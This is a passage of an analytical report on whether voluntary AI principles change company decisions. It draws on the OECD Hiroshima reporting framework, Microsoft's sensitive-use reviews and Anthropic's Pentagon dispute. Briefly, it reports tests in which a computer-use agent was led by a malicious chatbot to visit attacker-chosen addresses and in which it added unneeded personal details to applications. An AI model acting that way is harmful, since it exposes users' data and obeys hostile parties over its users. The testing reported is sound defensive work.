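Tests seem to have led to more changes whose cause a reader can trace. Sompo and AI Singapore analysed their fraud model's mistakes, found that some of the training data was mislabelled, and corrected it. After this and other revisions, the model's accuracy in detecting fraud rose by 12%. Cyber Sierra, which automates security questionnaires, noticed during development that its agent was relying on expired documents, so it reorganised them to let the agent use only current ones. Google's work on skin tones is a third case in which someone found a fault and then changed the system.

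Google and three Singapore government agencies tested agents that can operate a computer, including one that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application didn't need. In another test, a malicious chatbot sometimes got the agent to visit web addresses chosen by the attacker. IMDA suggests safeguards for both problems but doesn't report that anyone added them. In a separate project, the consultancy Knovel used seven accounts with different permissions to test whether a property company's agent would leak restricted information. IMDA's summary describes the method but doesn't give the result.

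Three repairs are too few to estimate how often tests change a system, especially when organisations choose which examples to report. Companies also make this sort of repair anyway. Sompo wanted to catch more fraud and Cyber Sierra's customers wanted correct answers, so both companies had a commercial reason to improve accuracy, even without an ethical principle.

The biggest restriction in all of this material, Google's limit on who could use its celebrity-recognition tool, didn't result from a failed test. Facial recognition is more dangerous in the wrong hands when it works perfectly than when it works badly, so no accuracy test would have given Google a reason to limit its customers. Tests are good at showing whether a system does what its makers intended. Principles have the most room to matter in deciding whether to offer it to everyone, because that decision requires a view about what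 is harmful.

Principles can also influence what people test. Google says it investigated the skin-tone discrepancy more closely because it had already studied the social context. Sompo and Cyber Sierra would have noticed their errors through ordinary quality control, but a company that checks only average accuracy can miss that a tool fails mainly for one group. Google's commitment to fairness may have led to the test that prompted the repair.

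None of these accounts describes a company postponing a launch because of a test result. MSD's delay comes closest, but MSD was waiting for a control it had already decided to build. The assurance pilot's testers were in the best position to observe such delays, since some of the applications they examined may not have launched yet. It would take little effort to ask the 17 organisations what the testers found, what the organisations fixed, and whether any launch dates moved.

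## The OECD's pilot of a reporting framework

The OECD's pilot, in the summer of 2024, tested only a questionnaire, unlike Singapore's assurance pilot, in which outside testers examined real products. Twenty organisations tried out draft questions about how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code and told the OECD how well the questions worked. The pilot didn't examine whether the code had changed any AI system.

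### What participants thought of the questions

The participants came from 10 countries and included large technology companies, start-ups, research institutes and firms that audit AI. The G7 Italian Presidency's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* summarises their feedback and dates the pilot from 19 July to 6 September, although the presidency's earlier overview gave 9 July as the start. Participants liked the draft's broad coverage and its close fit with the code. They also asked for improvements:

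- 14 wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions.
- 13 wanted more formatting options, such as bullet points and hyperlinks.
- 12 wanted clearer instructions, including word limits and examples.
- Nine wanted explanations of ambiguous terms, including "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents".
- Six wanted a better fit with other voluntary reporting schemes.
- Six wanted to know how the OECD would use and share their answers, and four of these worried about exposing confidential information.

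The request for definitions matters most for whether the code can change a decision. A rule against unreasonable risks can stop a project only if someone has decided which risks are unreasonable, and the OECD left that decision to the companies. The first question in the live version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, is how an organisation defines or classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks". A company that writes its own definition can easily choose one under which its products already comply, though a voluntary questionnaire could hardly have imposed a limit.

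### What confidentiality gained and cost

The G7 members decided not to disclose the pilot answers. According to the G7 Italian Presidency, this encouraged participants to be candid about their difficulties. That is plausible, because a company is more likely to admit that it postponed a launch if its competitors won't find out. But the published findings contain only feedback on the questionnaire, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the 20 organisations described stopping a project.

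As a compromise, participants suggested that organisations could choose to have their answers published only in aggregate. This would have worked well for stopped projects, because the OECD could have reported, for example, that four of 20 organisations had delayed a release for safety reasons, without naming them.

In the live framework, the OECD instead publishes every answer in full under the organisation's name and tells organisations to leave out anything confidential. Many companies would consider a cancelled product confidential. The pilot may therefore have collected franker answers than the live framework does, but outsiders cannot use them.

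### Questions that could reveal a changed decision

The first live version, launched in February 2025, has 39 questions in seven sections. None asks whether an organisation stopped, delayed or altered a system. Five would be natural places to mention such a decision, but OpenAI answered them fully without mentioning one.

| Question, in brief | Answer that would reveal a changed decision | What OpenAI answered in 2025 |
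|---|---|---|
| How do you test whether a system is fit to leave development? | A model failed, so we kept it in development | Described its testers and outside partners |
| How do test results inform what you do about risks? | A test led us to remove a feature | Results inform model tuning and decisions on deployment |
| How do you address incidents and misuse, including after release? | We withdrew a system after an incident | A register of risks, rules for users and monitoring |
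| How is risk management part of your governance? | Our reviewers refused a launch | Senior leaders review safety before major launches |
| Do you document the steps you take after incidents? | Our records show what we changed | Yes, including causes and corrective actions |

The OECD explicitly requests examples only in the last section, which covers topics such as digital literacy and the social benefits of AI. Companies therefore did not have to give an example of a risk that had changed their plans, though they did have to give examples of the good they were doing.

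### What OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reported

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains fairly strict rules. If a model reaches the company's "High" level of capability, OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, it requires them before developing the model further. But OpenAI doesn't name any model that it held back or changed under these rules.

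According to the report, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, access to versions of GPT-4o over several months before its launch. OpenAI says testers' findings often lead it to retrain a model or add safeguards, so GPT-4o may well have changed as a result, but the report refers readers to a separate document for the details.

OpenAI also bans the use of its tools for political campaigning and lets public figures opt out of having its models generate their likeness. These limits on customers would count as "restricted" on the outcome scale if OpenAI had originally planned to allow those uses, but it doesn't say whether it had. The company's internal reviews of incidents, which record corrective actions, would probably be better evidence, but the OECD asked only whether and how organisations keep such records.

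In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. The commitment is clear, but it doesn't show that Microsoft has ever paused anything. Microsoft also says that test results help it prioritise safeguards and check whether those safeguards work, but its examples are mostly improvements to the tests themselves, such as transcribing audio so that its existing software can check it. The company reports that employees submitted 396 cases to its team for sensitive uses in 2024. These were requests for guidance, and the figure doesn't show how many led to changes in a system.

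Microsoft is unusually specific about where one policy came from. It traces the framework that contains the promise to pause to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that it and 15 other organisations made in May 2024. It also lists the framework among new policies that it adopted to prepare for laws such as the European Union's AI Act. Neither explanation involves the Hiroshima code. The second also makes the framework weaker evidence that a voluntary commitment can lead to a new procedure, because the approaching law gave Microsoft a reason to write one anyway. The pledge may still have determined what the framework says.

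Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mostly refers readers to the Transparency Hub, a section of the company's website, and gives no other answer to four of the five questions in the table. On governance, Anthropic adds that it is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that it says aligns its governance with its mission. The report describes no decision to stop or change a system.

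Pilot participants had asked for hyperlinks, which let a company refer to existing pages instead of writing the same thing for several reporting schemes. But a company can edit its website at any time, so the linked page may no longer show the earlier plan.

### Reports from outside the United States

The reports from other countries are more varied, but they don't seem to contain much more about decisions. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan, seven from the United States and eight from six other countries. The review was a joint project of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit.

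TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections "not applicable" because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems. The German consultancy Data Privacy and AI used its report to outline how it advises clients. Neither organisation was building an advanced model, so neither was well placed to describe stopping one.

Telecoms operators and IT services companies, including several of the Japanese participants, described ethics committees, security rules and legal reviews that were part of their general risk management. Bogen and colleagues found these arrangements disciplined but not very specific to AI. The arrangements count as "procedure added" at most.

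Bogen and colleagues found that most answers across all 24 reports were high-level and hard to verify. Most organisations didn't clearly separate existing practices from planned or pilot ones. They described safety tests but rarely gave results such as error rates. The review mentions no project that an organisation stopped or altered, although Bogen and colleagues weren't specifically looking for one.

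The scope of the reports also makes it hard to tell whether principles changed decisions. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten described both these practices and specific models, and only one focused on models. A company-wide report can easily leave out a decision about a single use case.

### What the OECD found in the first reports

In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) analysed 20 of the reports for the OECD. In its summary of their work, the OECD (2025) concluded that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and reduce risks. These methods included adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

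This is a useful description of what companies say they do. But this was the first round of reports, so there was no earlier round to compare it with, and the claim that companies "increasingly" do these things is based on their own accounts.

The analysis also suggests that law, rather than voluntary principles, could explain any changes. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that organisations in the analysis emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

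Participants reported some internal benefits. *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says these benefits show that the framework is useful for building organisations' capacity and improving coordination. Bogen and colleagues add that answering the questions can help an organisation clarify who is responsible for what, consolidate its policies and find gaps. Finding a gap could lead a company to change a product, but none of these sources gives an example.

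A survey that Bogen and colleagues ran alongside their review may offer better evidence. They asked people whose organisations had submitted reports whether the process had helped to prompt changes to internal policies, and respondents could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no". Their article doesn't give the totals. If published, the totals could be roughly compared with the Australian agencies' survey, in which nine of 22 respondents said an assessment had changed their project, although a changed policy is weaker evidence than a changed project.

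### What version 2.0 changed

The questions in version 2.0, launched in May 2026, come closer to covering decisions. Question 2.A of the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is about how an organisation decides to deploy a system. The organisation has to explain who has the authority to decide, what evidence they need, who must sign off, and what safeguards must be in place. Other new questions cover how incident reports trigger corrective action and which internal bodies can make decisions rather than only give advice.

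These questions are much better than most in the first version. An ethics committee that can refuse a launch is very different from one that can only comment on it, and readers of the 2025 reports often couldn't tell which kind a company had.

But the OECD still doesn't ask what organisations decided. A company could answer that its chief risk officer must approve every launch after reviewing fairness test results, and that would be true whether the officer had refused ten launches in the past year or none. The company could add one sentence giving the number of deployments that the process had blocked, delayed or changed.

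Version 2.0 also replaces many written answers with tick-boxes. These make reports easier to compare, because a reader can count how many organisations say they use independent testers. They also leave less room for impressive prose. But a tick gives very little information. An organisation can tick a box to say it investigates the causes of incidents and applies the lessons, without describing an incident or a lesson.

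Companies that file reports also helped write the new version. IT Brief Australia reports that Microsoft worked on the OECD-led task force that developed it. Microsoft has a lot of relevant experience, and there is no sign that it opposed harder questions, but a company has little reason to propose a requirement to publish its cancelled launches.

By late November 2026, the OECD had published 35 reports dated that year, ten of them from France, which had none in the first round. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all reported again, so readers can compare two years of answers from the same company. If a rule in the first report is missing from the second, readers at least have a dated change to ask about.

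### Is disclosure a useful first step?

The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* argues that companies can, for the first time, publish comparable information about how they manage AI risks. Comparable reports could be valuable even if none describes a changed decision. Companies can copy better practices from each other, and business customers can ask a supplier why it lacks a safeguard that its competitor has. Governments could later base stricter requirements on questions that companies are used to answering.

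Starting with something easy also makes practical sense, because participation is voluntary and demanding proof would probably put many companies off. Bogen and colleagues found that, even without such a demand, fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that informed the first version had submitted a report.

The main objection is that reporting without fact-checking rewards good writing. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They don't check whether the answers are true. A company with skilled writers and a weak safety team could produce a better report than one with a strong safety team and less skilled writers.

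Bogen and colleagues found some signs of this. Some smaller developers mixed real information with promotion, and some large companies relied on documents they had already published when they could have given more detail. This criticism is more credible because the reviewers had some reason to be gentle. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all donate to Brookings, and one co-author had moved to Amazon by the time of publication.

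The OECD's one penalty is to remove an organisation from its public list of participants for giving inaccurate information or acting in a way that contradicts its report. Without routine checks, the OECD would mostly have to rely on others to discover the problem. The penalty also gives companies a reason to be vague, because it would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to take risks seriously than that Microsoft had broken its promise to pause development.

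Even the annual deadline may not be firm. Organisations are supposed to report at least every 12 months, but at least nine of the first 25 had no newer report on the OECD's list in late November 2026.

The OECD also wants the framework to encourage the adoption of AI, as well as to restrain risky projects. When it launched version 2.0, its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said that sharing practices would contribute to the adoption of AI across industries (OECD (2026)). The goal of encouraging adoption gives the framework's designers less reason to look for evidence of stopped projects, although the framework can still collect it.

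Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations state which parts of their reports an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was and what they found. The OECD didn't add this to version 2.0. An auditor could also help with confidentiality by inspecting a company's internal records and confirming how many launches it had refused or changed, and for what kinds of reasons, without identifying the products.

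## Reading companies' responsible-AI reports

Companies choose what goes into their own annual reports, so they could include the decisions that the OECD doesn't ask about. Microsoft is a good company to check, because it has described its review process in some detail each year since 2024. It has counted thousands of reviews, but its accounts of the process don't give the number of projects that reviewers refused, delayed or approved only with conditions.

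Some of Microsoft's case studies do describe changed designs, so a reader needs to look at the examples as well as the totals.

### How a project reaches a sensitive-use review

Microsoft reviews generative AI products before it releases them. Projects with more serious potential consequences, generative or not, also go through its Sensitive Uses programme, which dates from 2017. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), employees must report a project if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

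- have a major effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine human rights

Copilot for Security, which helps analysts investigate cyberattacks, is one example. The product team filled in an impact assessment and realised the project might qualify. A "Responsible AI Champion", a specialist from the team's own part of the company, helped it decide. The team submitted the project early in development, and the Sensitive Uses team confirmed it met the criteria. The two teams then listed the main risks, such as analysts coming across offensive material, and worked out safeguards. Projects with a particularly high impact also go to a panel with expertise in human rights, social science, privacy and security.

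The process depends on employees recognising that their project is sensitive, so a count of submissions leaves out any project that a team should have reported but didn't.

### What the reviewers can decide

In its 2025 report to the OECD, Microsoft distinguished three kinds of use:

- **Restricted uses** are those on which its Office of Responsible AI, a central team, has placed specific limits.
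- **Sensitive uses** are those that employees must report for extra review.
- **Unsupported uses** are foreseeable uses that Microsoft didn't design or test the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) sets out new rules for AI applications that the company obtains from other developers. The clearest prohibition is that a planned deployment in a restricted category "cannot proceed". If the deployment is a sensitive use, reviewers decide whether it needs more safeguards.

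But some of the restrictions come from law. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says that the company created new restricted uses to match the practices banned by the EU's AI Act, such as social scoring. Microsoft also surveyed its engineering teams to find existing products that might need adjusting, but the report doesn't state how many did need it. If Microsoft now turned down a social-scoring tool, the law would explain the decision better than its AI principles would.

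A sensitive-use review normally seems to end in approval with conditions. In 2025 Microsoft wrote that the process leads to requirements that "often go beyond the baseline" for other projects. The company can also refuse, as it once did when a Californian police department wanted real-time facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

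It is less clear who can refuse. Microsoft doesn't say in its descriptions of the programme who makes the final decision or what happens if a product team objects to a requirement. Microsoft wrote in 2024 that, in the general review of generative AI, senior experts who find a gap "agree on further mitigations" with product teams and their leaders. That sounds more like a negotiation than a ruling, although the experts can also impose requirements.

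### The figures, year by year

The table covers what Microsoft published about its reviews in each report.

| | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2023 | 2024 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Sensitive-use cases | 300 | No total in its account of the programme | More than 450 |
| Sensitive-use cases since 2019 | More than 900 | Not given | More than 1,900 |
| Share involving generative AI | Nearly 70% | 77% | Not given |
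| Share involving AI agents | Not given | Not given | More than 30% |
| Generative AI release reviews | Not given | More than 1,300 | Nearly 2,500 |
| Refusals, conditions or delays counted | None | None | None |
| Reasons for decisions | In case studies only | In case studies only | In case studies only |
| Outside check | Journalists tested one product | Auditors certified the management system for Microsoft 365 Copilot | Auditors certified management systems for at least nine products |

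Microsoft does undergo outside checks, but none of them covers its reviewers' decisions. Its certificates are for an international standard on managing AI, which Microsoft helped to develop. An auditor can confirm that a company has a suitable process and follows it without publishing how often that process stops a project. Outside firms and government institutes also test some of Microsoft's models. These tests can reveal faults in a product, but not how many projects the reviewers turned down.

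The web version of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* lists what the company has accomplished "at scale", including the number of people trained, laws examined and clinicians consulted. The list doesn't include the result of any review, although Microsoft could choose to advertise its decisions.

### Figures that Microsoft dropped or changed

Comparing successive reports can reveal more than reading one. For example, Microsoft's 2025 report describes the programme but omits the annual number of sensitive-use cases, which the company had given to the OECD as 396 for the same year. Someone who read only the annual reports would not have seen the figure, although there is no sign that Microsoft wanted to hide it.

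Microsoft resumed reporting the number in 2026, but for a different 12 months, which left out the first half of 2025. Employees submitted an estimated 150 cases in those six months. Subtracting the latest 450 cases from the total of 1,900 leaves about 1,450 by the middle of 2025, and the 900 cases in the first report and the 396 from 2024 account for about 1,300 of those. The estimate is rough because Microsoft rounds most of these figures.

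Microsoft also stopped reporting the share of cases involving generative AI and now reports the share involving agents instead. That is reasonable if nearly every case now involves generative AI, but it means the original series ends after two years. The specialist panel, which appears in the first two reports, is missing from the 2026 description of the programme. Microsoft may have abolished the panel or just left it out of the description.

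The reported test results have also become vaguer. In the first two reports, several case studies included failure rates before and after a fix. The three full product case studies in the 2026 report have none. Microsoft writes that a review of more than 2,000 generated images found "only a very small number" that were potentially harmful, and that tests of an office agent showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks. It doesn't say whether the comparison was with an earlier version, a competitor's product, the same agent without safeguards or something else.

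### What counts as a review

Microsoft variously describes its figure of nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews as cases that employees "submitted to receive guidance", as reviews, and as releases that the company assessed. These counts would match only if everyone who asked for guidance got a review and went on to release a product. If some teams gave up after the guidance, readers would especially want to know about those cases.

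The amount of work behind each review probably varies a lot. Nearly 2,500 reviews a year is about ten every working day. Microsoft has simplified the process and added quality checks. Employees now answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the relevant requirements. This may be a good way to save experts' time for difficult projects, but the near doubling in reviews since 2024 therefore doesn't show that experts examined twice as much.

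The sensitive-use figures have a similar problem. The team has to confirm that each submission meets the criteria, so some may turn out not to be sensitive, and Microsoft doesn't publish how many.

Companies' restrictions on customers could also provide evidence. Microsoft requires customers to apply for some services, including facial recognition and a tool that creates synthetic voices, and describes the conditions in its 2025 report. The number of applicants it rejected would show how often those conditions stopped a use.

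### The 2026 case studies on the outcome scale

The 2026 report covers products that Microsoft sells and AI that its own staff use. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* summarises four more case studies online: two memory features, a small model called Fara-7B that operates a computer, and Browse with Copilot, which carries out tasks on websites. The ratings for those four are based on the summaries and what the main report adds.

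| Case | What Microsoft reported | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-1, an image generator | Made a filter stricter after a child-safety review | Altered |
| MAI-Image-2, its successor | Added filters after tests, before offering it to developers | Altered |
| Copilot Cowork, an office agent | Asks before many actions; refuses to evaluate individual employees | Unknown |
| Copilot Health | Asks follow-up questions; opened first to selected US adults | Unknown |
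| Browse with Copilot | Simulated attacks, added protections and launched a preview | Altered if the tests prompted the protections |
| Memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Went through sensitive-use review | Described only |
| Memory in Foundry Agent Service | Assessed and managed risks | Described only |
| Fara-7B | Evaluated and tested the model before release | Described only |
| GitHub Copilot, for Microsoft's engineers | Limited which models can work on sensitive code | Unknown; restricted if it had planned wider use |
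| Copilot for human resources staff | Advisers check and finalise its drafts | Described only |
| Ask Microsoft, a customer assistant | Tests answers and halts deployment if quality is too low | Procedure added |
| Licensing Navigator | Links its answers to source documents | Described only |

MAI-Image-1 is the best example in the report, because Microsoft describes the system before and after the change. Testers found that the model sometimes drew children without being asked to, such as when a prompt requested people on a trampoline. The team tightened a filter to make the model depict children less often. It accepted that the filter would also block some harmless pictures, which makes the product slightly worse for customers.

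The change also seems to go beyond what the law requires, since a picture of children on a trampoline is legal. But it is hard to attribute the change to a principle. An image generator that produced disturbing pictures of children would badly damage Microsoft's reputation, and the company doesn't say which of its six AI principles, if any, led to the decision.

Copilot Cowork is harder to classify. The agent can send emails and arrange meetings, but it needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. It also refuses requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance. Some employers would probably pay for that feature, so leaving it out could cost Microsoft revenue. But Microsoft doesn't report that anyone had planned to offer it.

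A sensitive-use review of Copilot Health identified two main risks: answers based on unreliable sources, and answers given without important information about the user. The team addressed the second by having the system ask follow-up questions, since a user with calf pain, for example, might not think to mention a recent long-haul flight. This is a sensible safeguard, but Microsoft also says it built its principles into the design from the start, so the review may not have changed the plan.

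Microsoft released several products to a small group of users first. Cowork was available through an early-access programme in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June. Copilot Health opened in May to selected adults in the United States. Phased release is Microsoft's usual practice, so these limited releases do not by themselves show that a product was delayed or restricted.

### Earlier cases with clearer causes

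The earlier reports include a few examples that are easier to interpret. The one that most clearly links a review to a design is Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. Microsoft says the product team added safeguards to meet requirements that the Sensitive Uses team had issued. The tool is off by default, and a draft can't enter a patient's record until the radiologist approves it. Hospitals would probably have insisted on that approval anyway, and there is no record of an earlier design without it.

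In another example from 2025, Microsoft gave companies a separate switch for turning off web search in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The change gave people more control over their data, which fits the privacy principle well. But Microsoft says customers had repeatedly asked for the switch, so commercial demand is enough to explain it without the principle.

Before-and-after figures also need a close look. When testers played recordings to one of Microsoft's Phi-4 models, it inferred sensitive attributes, such as the speaker's personality or country of origin, in 27% of tests. Instructing the model not to do this cut the rate to 0.4%. But Microsoft released the model openly, so developers can run it without the instruction.

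The 2024 report has a more confusing pair of percentages. NewsGuard, an organisation of journalists that rates news sources, used Microsoft Designer to try to create images supporting false political stories. Of 275 images, 12%, or about 33, were problematic. Microsoft improved its safeguards, reran the prompts that had caused problems, and reported that 3.6% of the images were still problematic.

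Microsoft may have calculated the 3.6% by dividing the remaining failures by the original total of 275 prompts, because ten out of 275 is 3.6% and no whole number out of 33 is. In that case, about ten of the 33 or so prompts, or 30%, still got past the new safeguards. But Microsoft may instead have generated several images for each of those prompts, and 3.6% could be the share of those images that failed. The product improved either way, but readers can't tell by how much without knowing which total Microsoft used.

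### Why 600 reviews could mean almost anything

The same problem affects the main review figures. Suppose three imaginary companies each announce that they carried out 600 AI reviews last year.

| Invented figures | Strict reviewers | Idle reviewers | Early advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas that teams raised | 600 | 600 | 800 |
| Dropped before formal review | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Redesigned before formal review | 0 | 0 | 250 |
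| **Formal reviews** | **600** | **600** | **600** |
| Approved unchanged | 300 | 594 | 594 |
| Approved with conditions | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Refused | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Share of ideas stopped or changed | 50% | 1% | 57% |

At the first company, reviewers stopped or changed half of the projects. At the second, they approved nearly everything and refused six projects with incomplete paperwork. Both companies could truthfully publish the same sentence about 600 reviews.

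A count of refusals wouldn't be enough to judge these companies. The third company also refused only six projects, but its advisers had already talked teams out of 200 ideas and helped to redesign another 250. A reader who knew only the refusal rate would group it with the idle company, although it changed more projects than the strict company did.

Microsoft may resemble the third company. Its champions work inside product teams, the Copilot for Security team asked for a review early in development, and the central office writes guidance on new technologies before formal rules exist. If this works well, formal reviews should produce few refusals, but they would also produce few if reviewers were reluctant to refuse anything. To tell the difference, a reader would need to know how many ideas teams dropped or redesigned after early advice.

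A refusal rate can also fall without reviewers becoming more lenient. Suppose a company refuses 12 of 300 projects, or 4%. The next year it encourages employees to report anything they are unsure about, and they submit 300 easy projects in addition to 300 like the previous year's. If reviewers apply the same standard and again refuse 12, the rate drops to 2%. Microsoft's annual cases have grown by about half since 2023 and now include many more agents, so even a published refusal rate would be hard to compare between years.

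The most useful short disclosure would therefore give the number of projects that entered the process and how many of them were withdrawn, approved unchanged, approved with conditions, refused or still waiting. The categories should add up to the total, so that a company can't leave out an awkward one.

### Would publishing the totals cause harm?

Companies have some good reasons not to describe individual refusals, starting with customer confidentiality. Nearly 30% of Microsoft's recent sensitive-use cases were systems for particular customers. A bank wouldn't want its competitors to learn that Microsoft had turned down its request for a system to assess borrowers.

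A company-wide total, like the aggregate answers that participants in the OECD's pilot suggested, would avoid nearly all of this problem. A breakdown by industry would be riskier. About 135 of the cases were for particular customers, and only 10% of those, or 13 to 14 cases, were in financial services. If Microsoft reported a single refusal in such a small group, people in the industry might guess who was involved. Microsoft could reduce that risk by combining the smaller categories.

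Companies can reasonably withhold details of unreleased products to protect trade secrets, but that is a weak reason to leave out how many there were. If Microsoft said only that it had cancelled five projects, a competitor would learn very little.

Legal risk is the most serious of these concerns. If a reviewer warns that a product is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, the warning could help someone who later sues. The company already has a record of the warning, but publishing the total number of refusals might prompt lawyers to ask for it. Lawyers could also cite a low total to support a claim that the reviews were a formality, or a high one to suggest that the company often proposes dangerous products. A company might reasonably dislike both possibilities, though that is closer to a worry about embarrassment than to a duty of confidentiality.

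Microsoft already publishes totals of this sort for security problems. In 2025 its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft divides those cases into 13 categories, whose shares add up to 100%. It decided that 28% were not vulnerabilities, and it couldn't reproduce 4.5%. The smallest category, at 0.1%, seems to contain a single case. These cases are also sensitive, since a careless description could help an attacker, but the percentages don't identify anyone's product or method.

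Publishing refusal figures could pressure reviewers to refuse a respectable number of projects, or lead teams to withdraw a project just before a refusal to keep it out of the count. Counting withdrawals and conditions alongside refusals would reduce the second problem. The first is harder to solve, but publishing the main reasons for refusals would reduce the risk, because refusals made only to fill a quota would be harder to explain.

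## Projects that were stopped, restricted or reversed, and why

Companies rarely publish how many AI projects they have stopped, restricted or reversed, so most of what outsiders know comes from individual cases, usually revealed by a lawsuit, a speech or a newspaper investigation. Because these are cases that someone wanted to discuss or couldn't keep secret, they can show that a principle sometimes changes a decision, but not how often.

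### Anthropic's two limits on military use

The best-documented case is Anthropic's refusal to let the US defence department use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued over the consequences, so the undisputed facts appear, with dates, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

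American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave commercial customers. These allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited the two uses. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while the two were discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on the two uses.

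On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military contractors as well as the military, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused two days later. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

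This case counts as "restricted" on the outcome scale because the customer had demanded that the existing limits be removed and set a deadline, and the unrestricted deployment didn't go ahead. Keeping an existing safeguard normally rates "described only".

### Was a principle the reason?

Anthropic had a different main reason for each limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and argued that where it is legal, the law has fallen behind the technology. The US government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Legal compliance doesn't explain this limit, because the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses.

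Anthropic's limit on weapons rests mainly on concerns about reliability. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current models weren't reliable enough, and said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon improve them. A careful manufacturer with no stated ethical principles might also refuse to sell a product for a job in which its mistakes could kill people. The surveillance limit is therefore better evidence that a principle can constrain a company, although Anthropic also had a technical concern there, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

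The main alternative explanation is that Anthropic wanted publicity. A Pentagon memo accused the company of using the negotiations for public relations, and a reputation for caution presumably helps it win some customers and recruits. But Amodei made the same arguments in private emails to the Pentagon, in an exchange that began in December 2025, before newspapers covered the dispute. Anthropic also spent three months trading draft contract language, which it would have had little reason to do if it mainly wanted a public quarrel.

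Other suppliers provide a rough comparison. Hegseth told Anthropic that no other vendor had raised the same concerns. Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon had signed an agreement with Elon Musk's xAI and, citing the New York Times, that it was close to one with Google. If these companies made different choices with the same customer, the reason is probably particular to Anthropic, such as its principles or its commercial position. Because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, the refusal restricted only its use of Claude.

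The rule that Anthropic defended was a specific prohibition in its usage policy, not a principle from Australia, Singapore or the G7. The rule was purely contractual, and Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude. A vaguer clause that only looked like a limit might have satisfied both sides. In a leaked memo attributed to Amodei, the chief executive accused OpenAI of accepting something like that in its Pentagon deal and called it "safety theater". OpenAI is a competitor, so the accusation needs some caution, but it suggests that Anthropic knew an easier option existed.

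### What the refusal cost

Anthropic knew about both threats when it refused, so it accepted the risk of the losses that followed. It lost its Pentagon contracts. It told the California court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company says the designation has already cost it billions in lost business. Anthropic has a reason to make both estimates high, because it is trying to win a lawsuit. But the court recorded that more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, and that one partner had switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

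How much of this resulted from the principle depends partly on why the government acted, and two courts have disagreed about that. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under a different law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not that kind of risk under the law. In April, the same court had called the refusal the "impetus"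 for the designation, in an order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

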